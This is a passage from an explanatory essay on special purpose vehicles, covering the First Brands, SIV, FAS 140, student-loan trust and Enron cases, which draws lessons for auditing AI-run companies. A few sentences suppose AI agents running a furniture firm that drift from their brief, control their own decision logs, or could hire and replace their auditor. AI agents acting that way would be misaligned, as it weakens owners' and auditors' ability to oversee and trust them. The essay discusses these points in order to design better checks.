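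Executives told De Luca that First Brands' European programs worked differently. The funders there were usually regulated banks, and many drew data directly from the company's accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA were among those that turned First Brands down after finding problems with its information. The executives worked for First Brands and may prefer to portray the American lenders as careless, but neither case offers a closer comparison of good and bad checking.

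The auditor was also a weak check. De Luca reported that First Brands chose its outside auditor so that it could "do what we want", though he said the auditor's work needed further investigation (*Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). He also identified $720 million of transfers to entities connected with Patrick James. James replied that the transfers appeared in the company's ledger, that about $600 million had gone back to the company, and that the report cited no document showing wrongdoing by him.

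De Luca found that First Brands and its vehicles had mixed their assets and cash so extensively that there were "colorable" claims (plausible enough to pursue) for substantive consolidation (*Colorable fraud substantive consolidation claims emerge in First Brands*, 9fin). No court had decided to pool First Brands and its vehicles based on his report. He asked for more than his $7 million budget but did not get it. In June 2026, Bank of America and another lender, Aequum, were still fighting over the same car parts, and the judge temporarily barred Aequum from distributing the money from their sale (*First Brands Lender Can't Distribute Cash From Bankruptcy Sales*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). An affiliate of First Brands owed Aequum more than $40 million.

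First Brands' new managers hoped to repay creditors by suing former insiders and financiers. The plan depended on recovering about $2 billion from these lawsuits, most of which nobody had filed. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it on August 24, 2026, and on September 1 he converted the remaining bankruptcy cases to chapter 7, under which a trustee liquidates what is left. He did not rule on the fraud allegations.

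### An insurance vehicle with a public supervisor

In the European Union, one kind of special purpose vehicle answers to a public authority as well as to its investors. For example, an insurer that wants €100 million of protection against a severe storm pays a premium to a vehicle, which sells €100 million of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. If the storm comes, the vehicle pays the insurer, and the bondholders lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get it back with interest.

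Under the EU's Solvency II rules, a national supervisor must authorize the vehicle before it takes on any risk. The people who run it must be fit for the job, and it must report to the supervisor every year. It must also be *fully funded*, meaning its assets must cover the most it could owe the insurer. The bondholders' claims rank behind the insurer's.

Full funding is unusually easy to check because the contract fixes the maximum payout at €100 million, and the supervisor can compare that figure with the value of the vehicle's assets. A car-loan trust has no equivalent check, because the value of its assets depends on what several thousand borrowers eventually pay. The insurer also has a reason to check, since it can count the protection towards its own capital requirements only if the arrangement meets the rules.

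Supervision does not guarantee that a vehicle's assets are real. In 2023 the reinsurance arranger Vesttoo went bankrupt after letters of credit that were supposed to back its deals proved invalid. Many of those deals ran through vehicles in Bermuda, which supervises its insurance industry. A forged bank letter can mislead a supervisor just as a false certificate can mislead a trustee.

A reporter for Inner City Press (2026) asked Jay Clayton, the US attorney whose office charged the Tricolor executives, whether looser bank regulation made such frauds easier. He answered that supervision would not have stopped this one. That may be right about supervisors who watch the banks, because they would have seen Tricolor's figures third-hand. His answer is less convincing for a supervisor who could inspect the vehicle's own accounts. Such a supervisor could also check things no lender cares about,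 such as how a servicer treats borrowers, although it would not lose money by missing them.

### When checking worked

Car loans are simple assets, and Tricolor's banks had hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, yet the alleged fraud lasted about seven years. The banks had no data that hadn't passed through Tricolor. The same problem existed at First Brands, where some of those best placed to ask questions were also investing other people's money or had resold part of the invoices.

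Most of the checks that succeeded were made by parties who were about to risk their own money and wanted to see more than a summary. The European banks that refused First Brands were among them. Prosecutors say that talks with lenders and buyers who considered rescuing the company in 2025 also failed when it could not supply the financial information they wanted. Nelson Mullins advises lenders to get read-only access to a borrower's accounting system and bank accounts, so that they can trace assets and cash "without relying on the people whose conduct is in question".

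The garden-furniture company could be fairly easy to check on these terms. Its bank could send statements directly to an outside auditor, who would see instalments arriving long after the sofas were delivered and payments to other firms to buy their consumer loans. The AI agents' own log of their decisions would be more detailed, but it would have the same weakness as Tricolor's spreadsheets unless somebody else controlled it. The auditor would also need a reason to care about the answer. A lender whose contract capped customer credit would have one, but an auditor whom the agents could hire and replace might not.

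## Fixed rules and where discretion goes

A special purpose vehicle is *passive* if its designers made all of its decisions before it opened. The "robot firms" that Gorton and Souleles describe are passive in this sense. Such a company would be the easiest kind to audit, because its managers would have nothing to decide.

A fixed rule pairs an event with a response, such as "if losses pass 5%, stop paying the sponsor". It works only if the designers foresaw the event and somebody can tell when it has happened. Even with car loans, designers can't foresee everything. When a borrower dies, loses a job or drives into a flood, the servicer has to choose between repossessing the car and giving the family another month. The deal as a whole therefore still depends on someone's judgment, even if the trust is passive.

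Vehicles differ in how much their designers leave open:

| Entity | What remains to be decided | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through trust | What to do about late payers | Servicer |
| Car-loan trust | The same, and whether to replace a failing servicer | Servicer, occasionally investors |
| Managed loan fund | Which loans to buy and sell, within limits | Fund manager |
| Company with one hotel | Room rates, repairs, staffing and suppliers | Owner or a hired management company |
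| Ordinary company | All of this, and which business to be in | Directors and managers |

A pass-through trust gives each investor a share of whatever the borrowers pay, in proportion to their investment. It does not divide its notes into senior and junior. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, lists that division as one of the features that distinguish structured finance from traditional pass-throughs. A managed loan fund might hold loans to 200 companies, which its manager may trade for the first few years as long as the portfolio keeps passing tests such as a cap on loans to any one industry.

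The hotel's managers make a wider variety of decisions than the fund's, even though the hotel company may own only one building and the fund may own thousands of different loans over its life. A narrow purpose therefore doesn't make an entity passive, and most AI-run companies would probably belong near the bottom of the table.

### A vehicle on "auto pilot"

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, set the strictest written test of passivity in FAS 140, a standard it issued in September 2000. The standard let a bank that sold mortgages to a *qualifying special purpose entity* leave them off its balance sheet. That was valuable because regulators make banks hold capital against the loans on their books.

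Gorton and Souleles list four conditions for an entity to qualify:

- The sponsor cannot dissolve it alone, and unrelated parties hold at least 10% of the value of the interests in it.
- Its permitted activities are significantly limited, and its founding documents specify all of them.
- It holds only passive assets, which require no decisions.
- It may sell assets other than cash only in "automatic response" to certain events.

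A majority of the investors also had to approve any change in the permitted activities, according to a staff memo that Cox (2007), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sent to Congress. The memo explains that FASB intended these entities to run on "auto pilot".

The condition on sales was demanding. If a trust's documents require the trustee to sell a bond when its rating falls below a certain grade, the sale is an automatic response. If the documents only allow the trustee to sell, somebody has to choose, and the trust no longer qualifies. The trustee also can't sell early, even if they see trouble coming. FASB accepted this restriction because its test for a real sale was whether the bank had given up control, and anyone who can choose which assets to sell has some control over them.

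Sponsors had a strong reason to stay within these limits. After Enron collapsed, FASB made companies include many vehicles in their accounts if they bore most of the risk, even if they had few votes. It exempted qualifying entities, so a bank could keep most of the risk of a mortgage pool and still leave the pool off its balance sheet, as long as the vehicle was passive. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* describes the resulting split between "actively managed" vehicles and "passive" securitizations. The exemption also gave banks a reason to describe a vehicle as passive when it was not fully passive.

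The standard left a lot of discretion in servicing. The assets could not require decisions "other than those required in servicing", but servicing included monitoring late payers, foreclosing on them and selling their houses. FASB did apply its limits to special servicers, the firms that take over troubled commercial mortgages, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FASB Gives Little Slack to Commercial MBS Special Servicers*. Servicers' discretion hardly mattered while nearly all borrowers paid on time.

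### When borrowers stopped paying

Many subprime mortgages charged a low rate for two years and then a much higher one. Suppose a borrower can afford $1,200 a month, and in June the servicer sees that the payment will rise to $1,700 in September. Keeping the old rate might prevent a default. But FAS 140's guidance discussed a servicer's discretion only for loans that were already delinquent or in default. If rewriting a loan earlier showed that the bank still controlled it, the bank might have to put the mortgages back on its balance sheet. For this reason, some lenders hesitated to help borrowers.

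On June 15, 2007, Barney Frank, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, and other members asked the SEC whether a servicer could work out a loan once default was "reasonably foreseeable". A week later FASB held a forum with thirty participants and observers, including investors, auditors and servicers. They generally agreed that working out such a loan takes the same kind of judgment as working out one already in default. The SEC staff concluded in July that a bank would keep its off-balance-sheet treatment if servicers worked out these loans. They also pointed out that FAS 140 had never stopped servicers from modifying loans. The trust's contracts and the law determined what a servicer could do, and FAS 140 covered only the bank's accounting.

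The servicer still had to contact the borrower, assess what they could pay and have a reasonable basis for expecting default. IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting news site, warned that the servicer could also make only the kinds of changes permitted after a default.

Contacting borrowers individually was slow, so the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, devised a plan under which a servicer could treat a whole category of loans as at risk and change their terms by letter. A borrower who made two payments on the new terms would count as having agreed to them. The SEC's chief accountant supported the plan in January 2008, about six months after his staff had described default as foreseeable only when somebody had contacted the borrower. By then, a vehicle could still count as running on "auto pilot" while its servicer rewrote thousands of contracts.

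FAS 140 probably delayed some modifications in the first half of 2007, and it made lenders cautious about going further. It explains much less well why so few borrowers got help later, since the SEC had by then removed most of the accounting risk. Servicers still faced restrictive contracts, tax rules that also required the trusts to be passive, and a duty to show that a modification would leave the trust better off than foreclosure. White and Kroeker (2008), two SEC officials, told the Senate that the SEC's guidance had been "vital", though they were describing their own agency's work.

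FASB later abolished the category. Law Journal Newsletters' *More Bad News for Structured Finance* (2008) reported that losses of hundreds of billions of dollars had led regulators and politicians to demand changes, and warned that consolidating these vehicles would put more pressure on lenders already reporting huge losses. FASB published its proposal in September 2008, and at a public meeting that November it presented the end of the qualifying entity as one of its main improvements (FASB, 2008). FASB's *Briefing Document* explains that the change was meant to increase transparency by letting readers of a company's accounts see its continuing involvement with assets it had transferred.

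Two new standards, issued in June 2009, took effect in 2010. Statement 166 governs whether a transfer counts as a sale, and Statement 167 governs who must include a vehicle in their accounts, according to Mondaq (2009). Statement 167's test depends partly on who can direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. Accountants, who had spent nine years checking that nobody made decisions for these vehicles, now had to identify who did. In a pool of mortgages, the most important activity is usually dealing with borrowers who can't pay. If the sponsor services the loans and also owns the remainder, as in the car-loan example, it generally has to put the pool on its own balance sheet.

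### Trading inside numerical limits

In a *structured investment vehicle* (SIV), by contrast, only the limits were fixed, and a manager could trade actively within them. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2009), an SIV issued short-term commercial paper and medium-term notes, bought longer-term assets and earned the difference in interest. If it borrowed at 5% and bought bonds paying 5.3%, it would earn $30 million a year on $10 billion of bonds, before fees. But the bonds might last five years and the borrowing only three months, so the manager had to keep finding new lenders.

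An SIV's contracts set roughly three kinds of limit. A capital limit required the assets to be worth more than the debt by some margin. A liquidity limit required enough cash and bank credit to cover payments falling due soon. Market-risk limits capped how much the vehicle could lose if interest or exchange rates moved by a set amount. Breaching a limit restricted what the manager could do, and a serious breach forced the vehicle to wind down. The contract for Golden Key, a variant called an "SIV-lite", listed fourteen events that would start a wind-down and thirteen that would let creditors enforce their security, according to an English judgment published by the National Archives.

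*The Design and Risk Management of Structured Finance Vehicles* (2016) gives an example of a capital limit. A vehicle has assets worth $100 million and owes $92 million on its senior notes. Its assets must stay above 1.04 times that debt, or $95.68 million, so a fall of 4.32% forces a sale. If the assets fetch their full market value, the senior noteholders get everything back and $3.68 million remains for the junior investors.

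But a forced seller rarely gets full value. If buyers pay 10% less, the sale raises $86.1 million and the senior noteholders lose about 6% of their money. They lose money whenever the discount exceeds 3.8%. Raising the limit to 1.06 would protect them against a discount of up to 5.7%, but then a fall of only 2.5% would force the sale. The best limit depends on how much prices normally move and how large the discount in a forced sale would be, and the designers had to estimate both beforehand.

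Outsiders checked these limits far more thoroughly than Tricolor's lenders checked its car loans. According to *SIVs* (Tabe 2007), a report for the rating agency Moody's, each SIV's manager priced the whole portfolio at least weekly. An operations team collected the prices from sources named in a manual, and the traders had no material influence on them. Moody's received the results every week, and every month or quarter auditors compared a random selection of these prices with prices they had found independently. Moody's also rated the quality of each manager.

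Tabe's report, subtitled "An Oasis of Calm in the Sub-prime Maelstrom", came out on July 20, 2007. Tabe counted 28 SIVs with $370 billion of assets. Less than a quarter of those assets were mortgage securities, about half of them American, and most of the vehicles had no direct exposure to US subprime mortgages. He argued that the vehicles were "not structured to forcibly liquidate assets in times of crisis", because they could first draw on bank credit lines and sell their most liquid bonds. He expected their ratings to remain stable.

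### How the vehicles ended

The commercial paper market froze the following month. Cheyne Finance became the first SIV forced into a wind-down when it breached a "major capital loss" trigger, according to GlobalCapital's *End of an era as Cheyne SIV finally liquidated*. It wasn't obviously insolvent. According to the judgment, National Archives' *Cheyne Finance Plc, Re*, the receivers believed the assets were still worth enough to pay everyone, and they had enough cash to last until early November. After that they would have to sell assets without being able to predict the price or how fast they would sell. The first rounds of sales recovered 44% of face value, according to the 2016 design paper.

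Ratings fell quickly too. S&P cut the most senior notes of one SIV-lite from AAA to CCC+ (*SIV-lite vehicles take massive hit from S&P*). Moody's downgraded fifteen SIVs in a single day, affecting $101 billion of debt (Johnson, *Moody's Downgrades 15 SIVs*). The average SIV's net asset value, the cushion left for junior investors, fell by nearly half between July and December (InvestmentNews, *Structured investment vehicles tank in 2007*). In a vehicle with an 8% cushion, a 4% fall in the value of the assets would be enough to cause that drop.

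The checks on prices had mostly worked, and everyone could see the cushions shrinking. But the limits suited the markets of the previous few years. Moody's had estimated possible losses partly from past price movements, and after July it assumed larger ones. "The pricing paradigm has shifted", its analyst said in *SIV pain resurfaces through ratings*. By then the vehicles had already borrowed, and the new assumptions only made them look weaker.

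The limits were also set as if each vehicle would be selling alone. When many SIVs owned similar bonds and had similar triggers, one vehicle's forced sale lowered the prices at which the others had to value their own bonds. A limit that protects one vehicle's lenders can therefore do harm when many vehicles have it. The Basel Committee warned in 2009 that such triggers could be highly correlated and so make a downturn worse.

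The structured investment vehicle (SIV) may be the closest thing in finance to an AI-run company with discretion within measurable limits. Its history suggests that the limits need a margin for unprecedented conditions, and that somebody should consider what happens if many companies reach them at once. This could be a particular problem if the companies all use the same AI model, because they might all respond to a shock in the same way. The design paper proposes that investors commit in advance to add capital when a vehicle gets into trouble. In its model, this reduces losses and makes a forced sale less likely, but someone has to be able to pay when money is scarce.

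Sponsors rescued many of the largest SIVs. Citigroup, HSBC and other banks first looked for a way to avoid selling when prices were lowest. Several large US banks planned a shared fund to buy SIV assets, but the plan failed. In November 2007 HSBC announced that it would take over the funding of its two SIVs, which had about $45 billion of assets, and in December Citigroup took $49 billion of SIV assets onto its balance sheet. Neither bank had a legal duty to rescue the vehicles.

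Banks had made firmer promises to a wider group of vehicles that issued commercial paper. Corrigan (2023), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Banks*, found that by the third quarter of 2008 the largest banking groups had committed more than $300 billion to such vehicles, effectively guaranteeing most of the vehicles' debt. According to the Basel Committee, some senior managers hadn't known how much support their firms might have to give their vehicles.

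Sigma Finance, another SIV, had no large bank behind it. It survived for more than a year by selling assets and borrowing against them, but in September 2008 it failed to meet its lenders' demands for more collateral. The UK Supreme Court's *In Re Sigma Finance Corporation* (2009) records that Sigma ended with about $450 million of cash against $6.2 billion of secured debts, or seven cents on the dollar. Sigma's noteholders fared differently from Citigroup's more because of the sponsor than because of the limits.

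Sigma's designers had also planned in detail for its failure. After a default, a trustee had 60 days to divide the assets into separate pools for short-term and long-term debts. During that time it was to pay debts as they fell due "so far as possible". The designers gave the trustee "absolute discretion" over which assets to put in which pool. But they apparently hadn't imagined that the cash would not cover the $1.35 billion due in those 60 days.

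Creditors whose notes fell due first argued that the trustee should pay them in order of date, which would have left nothing for the rest. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to one in October 2009 because the deed as a whole was meant to share a shortfall among creditors. Judges had read the same sentence carefully and reached opposite conclusions, so the deed had not really settled in advance who would be paid.

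The Basel Committee recommended that the governance of a vehicle match the amount of discretion its participants need. A structured investment vehicle (SIV) had a manager who could trade and a trustee who could divide up the assets, but nobody had clear authority to suspend a limit when obeying it would hurt everyone. All the major SIVs have since disappeared. Giving someone that authority would also be risky, because a manager who is losing money will usually find a reason to delay complying with the limit.

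### Trusts with no employees and many lawsuits

Even a vehicle that trades nothing can exercise a great deal of power through its contractors. The National Collegiate Student Loan Trusts, which challenged the US consumer bureau, are fifteen Delaware trusts that bought more than 800,000 private loans. Their founding agreements permit certain activities "and only these activities": acquiring the loans, issuing notes, arranging for servicing and doing whatever is "necessary, suitable or convenient" to that, along with looking after the trusts' property and paying their owners.

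The Third Circuit's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. National Collegiate Master Student Loan Trust* (2024) traces who acted for the trusts. They had no employees, so an *owner trustee* could act on their behalf. An administrator took on the trustee's duties as well as the trusts' own and hired servicers. A special servicer hired further firms, which ran lawsuits against borrowers in the trusts' names. The administrator could pursue ordinary collection suits without waiting for instructions, so the decision to sue a borrower could be made several contracts away from the trust.

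According to Orrick's *Trusts are covered persons subject to the CFPA* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) alleged that many of these suits were improper because either the trusts could not prove that borrowers owed the debts or the legal deadline for suing had passed. The bureau sued the trusts in September 2017 and filed a proposed settlement the same day.

The parties then disagreed about who spoke for the trusts. The owners, who were entitled to whatever remained after the notes were paid, wanted to settle. Noteholders and others objected. If the loans no longer covered the notes, the noteholders would bear most of the cost of a settlement and of any loans the trusts stopped collecting. The two sides also fought in Delaware's Court of Chancery over who could instruct the trusts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a federal judge refused to approve the settlement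 in May 2020 because the proper parties had not authorized the lawyers who signed it. Although the documents specified in detail what the trusts could do, it took nearly three years to establish that these lawyers could not settle for them.

The parties continued to litigate whether the bureau had any authority over the trusts. The bureau may take action against a person that "engages in" offering or providing a consumer financial product or service, which includes servicing loans and collecting debts. In their later petition to the US Supreme Court, National Collegiate Master Student Loan Trust (2024) and the other trusts called themselves "passive securitization trusts" and said the bureau was suing them for what third parties had done. If they were right, a firm could avoid the bureau's authority over its debt collection by having no staff, although the bureau could still pursue the collectors.

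In ruling against the trusts in March 2024, the Third Circuit relied on dictionaries, which define "engage" to include taking part in something, and on the trusts' own agreements, which state their purpose as "to engage in" the listed activities. The judges reasoned that the trusts took part in servicing and collection by contracting for them. The purpose clause was written to keep the trusts out of trouble, but its wording helped bring them under a regulator. Dechert's *Third Circuit Holds Securitization Trusts Are “Covered Persons” Under CFPA* (2024) emphasizes that the decision was based on that wording.

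Other drafters probably couldn't avoid this result just by removing the word "engage", because the trial judge had reached it mainly on the ground that collecting debts was a key part of the trusts' business, whoever did the work. On this view, a vehicle is answerable to a regulator for a decision its designers made in advance, much as a company is for one its managers make today. The Third Circuit did not decide whether the trusts were liable for their servicers' conduct, which it said would "likely be an entirely different matter".

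No court went on to decide that. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the trusts' appeal on December 16, 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review CFPB student loan trust lawsuit* (2025). A month later the trusts agreed to pay $2.25 million and stop collecting the debts in question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Student Loan Trusts Settle CFPB Suit After High Court Rejection* (2025). That was less than $3 for each loan the trusts had bought. Third parties objected again in February 2025. In April, before the judge ruled on the objections, the bureau, now under a new administration, and the trusts dropped the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB, Investment Trusts Ask Judge to Toss $2.25 Million Deal* (2025). They dismissed it with prejudice, so the bureau can't bring the same claims again, as CFPB's *National Collegiate Student Loan Trusts* records.

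The bureau had brought a separate case against the trusts and one of their servicers, the Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency, over failures in handling borrowers' requests. The original judgments required them to pay more than $5 million. According to the CFPB, a court narrowed the judgments in December 2025, keeping only certain duties to compensate borrowers who had asked for the legal protections available to military servicemembers.

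Suppose the garden-furniture company's owners react to its drift by giving its AI agents a fixed price list and a fixed procedure for late instalments. After 60 days, the agents must pass a debt to an outside collection firm. The agents now have almost no discretion over late payers, but somebody at the collection firm, or another AI, decides which customers to sue and what evidence is good enough. An auditor who examined only the agents would find that they had followed every rule. The owners would need to set limits for the collection firm too, and to name a person who can call off a lawsuit or sign a settlement.

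## When a sponsor reaches across the boundary

The noteholders in the car-loan example have no right to collect a shortfall from the car lender. If so many borrowers default that the $10 million cushion disappears, the lender can let the notes fail. But it may pay anyway, because it wants to sell more notes next year.

The boundary between a sponsor and its vehicle holds in law if a court would keep their assets and debts apart. For it to hold in practice, the sponsor must also leave losses and decisions with the parties the documents assign them to. True sales and separateness covenants mostly protect the legal boundary, and do little to stop a sponsor from volunteering money it doesn't owe or secretly running a vehicle it describes as independent.

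### Paying debts that nobody can enforce

*Implicit recourse* is support that a sponsor gives its vehicle without being legally required to. For example, the car lender could buy back defaulted loans at full price, or add unusually good loans to the pool.

Sponsors avoid promising in writing to support the vehicle, because a written promise would be ordinary recourse, which could undo the true sale and put the debt back on the sponsor's balance sheet. Gorton and Souleles conclude that the support has to be "subtle and rare".

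Investors rely on sponsors' support all the same. In 1997 Moody's wrote that many investors expected sponsors to rescue troubled deals voluntarily, and that many sponsors had done so. It listed fourteen notable cases in credit cards between May 1989 and November 1996. The usual reason for these rescues, given by the rating agency Fitch, is that a sponsor that lets a deal fail may find it harder to raise money in future.

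### How reputation can replace a contract

Gorton and Souleles built a model to show when such an unwritten promise is believable. In it, a bank has two projects that each cost $1 and either succeed or fail. The bank can improve the odds by choosing and monitoring its projects carefully, but investors can't see whether it does.

The bank can finance both projects itself or put one in a vehicle. The vehicle can't go bankrupt in practice, so its investors don't charge for the cost of a bankruptcy, but the bank loses a tax deduction on the vehicle's debt. The bank gains from using a vehicle if the expected saving on bankruptcy costs exceeds the lost tax benefit, which is more likely if the bank is risky.

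The difficulty comes when the bank can see how the projects have turned out before it decides which one goes into the vehicle. It will keep a success for itself and hand over a failure. Suppose, to use invented odds, that each project has an independent 90% chance of success:

| Outcome | Chance | Vehicle's investors, without support | Vehicle's investors, with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects succeed | 81% | Repaid in full | Repaid in full |
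| One succeeds and one fails | 18% | Not repaid in full | Repaid in full, with the bank's help |
| Both fail | 1% | Not repaid in full | Not repaid in full |

Without support, investors are repaid in full only 81% of the time, although each project succeeds 90% of the time. In the model, the vehicle's expected income is then less than the amount investors would have lent, so they refuse to lend. If the bank could bind itself to cover the vehicle whenever its own project succeeded, investors would accept a lower promised repayment. The bank would end up as well off as if it had assigned the projects before knowing the results.

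But in a one-time deal, the bank has no reason to keep its word. If its own project succeeds and the vehicle's fails, it saves money by refusing to help. Investors can foresee this, so the deal never happens.

The result can change if the bank comes back to investors every year. Suppose they keep buying the vehicle's notes as long as the bank has always helped when it was supposed to, but never buy again after a single refusal. The bank will then help if

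(V − V₀) / r ≥ F − y

Here V is the bank's annual value with a supported vehicle, V₀ is its annual value without one, and r is the interest rate. The left side is today's value of being able to use vehicles forever. On the right, F is what the vehicle owes and y is what its failed project brings in, so the difference is what the bank saves by refusing support once.

In a made-up example, support costs a sponsor $3 million now, and continued access to securitization is worth $1 million a year, starting next year. The sponsor's discount factor is 0.9, so it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a dollar the year after at 81 cents, and so on. The stream is worth $1 million × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or $9 million, so the sponsor pays the $3 million. At a discount factor of 0.75, the stream is worth $3 million and the sponsor is indifferent, and at any lower factor it lets the vehicle fail.

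A sponsor that might not survive has less reason to protect its reputation. If the same sponsor has a one-in-six chance of failing each year, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and any further weakening would make it refuse support. Implicit support is therefore least dependable when the sponsor is in trouble, which is also when investors most need the legal boundary to hold.

Support also depends on how long investors would shut out a sponsor that refused to help. Gorton and Souleles assume, for simplicity, that they would do so forever. In the illustration, being shut out for three years would cost the sponsor only about $2.4 million, so it would refuse to help. Four years would cost it about $3.1 million, so it would pay. The model also allows many other outcomes, including one in which nobody ever buys the vehicle's notes, so it shows only that reputation can sustain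 support.

The historical record broadly fits the model. In a comment published with Gorton and Souleles's paper, the economist Peter Tufano cites evidence on nineteen credit card securitizations that got into trouble between 1987 and 2001. Sponsors supported seventeen of them, and the sponsors of the other two failed. But the cases clustered in time, which suggests to Tufano that recessions caused the trouble, rather than banks putting their worst loans in the vehicles. Some banks that gave support also took longer than usual to issue new notes, although the largest did not. After banks took structured investment vehicles back onto their balance sheets in 2007, *Banks, Banking, and Crises* linked this work on implicit contracts to the pressure on sponsors to provide funding.

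### What credit card investors charged for

If investors expect a sponsor to rescue its vehicle, they should care whether the sponsor can afford to. Gorton and Souleles tested this on credit card notes issued between 1988 and 1999. They looked first at the most senior notes, all rated AAA by Moody's. If only the legal boundary mattered, the sponsor's own credit rating should have made little difference to the interest rate on these notes.

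They measured each note's spread at issue. Their comparison allowed for the year and for lasting differences between trusts, so it relied mainly on sponsors whose ratings had changed. Across 229 notes, sponsors with the lowest ratings in the sample paid 46 basis points more than those rated AA, a difference about as large as the average spread. That difference would cost the car lender an extra $414,000 a year on its $90 million of notes.

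The gap was 51 basis points for the 167 notes with enough data to control for the notes' structure, the age of the card accounts and the share of card debt written off. Both estimates are statistically significant. In a larger sample of 411 notes that included junior ones, a weak sponsor still raised the spread by 42 basis points, more than the 29 that investors charged for holding a junior note.

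Tufano's main worry was that a weak bank may have weak customers. If its cardholders and its other borrowers get into financial trouble together, both the bank's rating and its card notes will suffer, even if nobody expects a rescue. The controls account for part of this problem, but not for everything investors knew about the cardholders.

The same pattern could also mean that investors distrusted the legal boundary. A failing sponsor might persuade a judge to treat the vehicle's assets as its own, as LTV briefly did. The sponsor's insolvency can also trigger early repayment of card notes, and the sponsor may stop servicing the accounts properly. These risks would make investors charge a weak sponsor more interest. The data clearly show that investors considered the sponsor's strength as well as the vehicle's assets, but not how much of the extra interest reflected doubts that the sponsor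 would rescue the vehicle.

Gorton and Souleles also tested whether riskier banks securitize more, using 5,012 quarterly observations of almost 400 banks from 1991 to 2000. Among banks that had securitized card loans, the lowest-rated had a securitized share of assets about 3.4 percentage points higher than those rated AA, after adjusting for lasting differences between banks. The average share across the full sample was 3.3%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on interest rates because the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance and the pattern varied with the method.

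A sponsor that expects to pay for bad loans has a reason not to make them. To create this incentive, US law has required securitizers since the financial crisis to keep a 5% stake in their deals. Levitin (2013) argues that in credit cards, implicit recourse solves the incentive problem, rather than a formal stake. Informal support across the boundary can therefore make the vehicle safer, but the sponsor's own shareholders and regulators may think it has shed a risk that it still bears. For this reason, US bank regulators issued guidance in 2002 on how examiners should detect such support.

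### Enron's 3% test

The energy company Enron also gave implicit recourse. In December 1999 it sold about $324 million of notes and equity backed by a pool of loans, with no recourse to Enron. Several of the loans soon defaulted, and in 2001 Enron bought back all the outstanding notes at full value plus interest to protect its reputation, according to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the inquiry by a committee of Enron's board.

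Enron is better known for the opposite abuse, describing certain vehicles as independent while its own employees controlled them and Enron bore nearly all their risk.

Enron wanted to borrow for new projects without hurting its credit rating. Under the accounting rules of the time, it could leave a vehicle's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the vehicle, invested an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout the deal. The other 97% could be borrowed.

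### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Since they controlled it jointly, Enron kept its debt off the balance sheet. When CalPERS agreed to leave in 1997 for $383 million, Enron needed a new partner quickly and set up Chewco. (The names come from *Star Wars*.)

Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, first proposed to run Chewco himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders, so the job went to Michael Kopper, who worked for him. Enron failed to find any outside investors. By the end of the year, Chewco had the following funding:

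| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| "Equity" | $11.5 million |

The equity came to almost exactly 3%. But Kopper and a friend had put in only about $125,000 of it, and Barclays had lent the remaining $11.4 million to two companies that owned part of Chewco. In the paperwork, the loans were "certificates" and the interest was "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment.

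Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million of cash as security, which JEDI supplied. That money was plainly not at risk. Even if the rest counted as outside equity, it came to only about $4.9 million, or 1.3% of Chewco's funding. Enron should therefore have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from the start.

Enron did not correct its accounts until November 2001. The correction added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and between $561 million and $685 million for each of the next three years. By then, Kopper and his friend had received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment.

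Powers and colleagues could not establish whether carelessness or self-interest caused the failure, partly because Kopper would not talk to them. They pointed out that Enron had every reason to get the structure right. Another $6.6 million of real outside money might have let Enron legally keep about $700 million of debt off its books, if Chewco also passed the control test. So even if Chewco had followed the rules, investors could have been left with a poor idea of what Enron owed.

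### The Raptors

Four later vehicles, called the Raptors, were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments in other companies. Such protection, called a hedge, normally comes from an outsider who accepts the risk for a fee.

Enron created the first Raptor in April 2000. LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed while he was Enron's finance chief, put in $30 million of outside money. Enron contributed about $537 million in its own shares and contracts to receive more of them.

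Before any hedging began, LJM2 had to get its money back with a large profit. Enron arranged this by paying the vehicle $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when they were trading at $68. In effect, Enron was betting that its own share price would fall. The vehicle then paid $41 million to LJM2, and the accountants still counted LJM2's original $30 million as at risk.

The vehicle then agreed to cover future losses on about $734 million of Enron's investments, in return for any gains. If those investments fell by $100 million, the vehicle would owe Enron $100 million and would pay mostly with the shares Enron had given it. Enron could report a gain to cancel the loss, but nobody outside the company had taken on the risk. William Powers, the committee's chairman, told Congress that Enron "was hedging with itself", according to *Senate Hearing 107-773*.

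Since Fastow signed for the vehicle, nobody on its side had much reason to object to anything Enron wanted. Enron had a large stake in Avici, a technology company whose shares peaked at $162.50 on August 3, 2000. In mid-September, when the shares were at about $95, the two sides agreed to hedge the stake but dated the contract August 3. That let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened.

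The scheme worked only while Enron's share price held up. By early 2001, both its investments and its own shares were falling, and two of the Raptors could not pay what they owed. Enron gave them further contracts for its shares, worth more than $800 million, then closed all four Raptors in September. In October it announced a $544 million loss on them, and it filed for bankruptcy less than two months later. Over the five quarters to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, not counting the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

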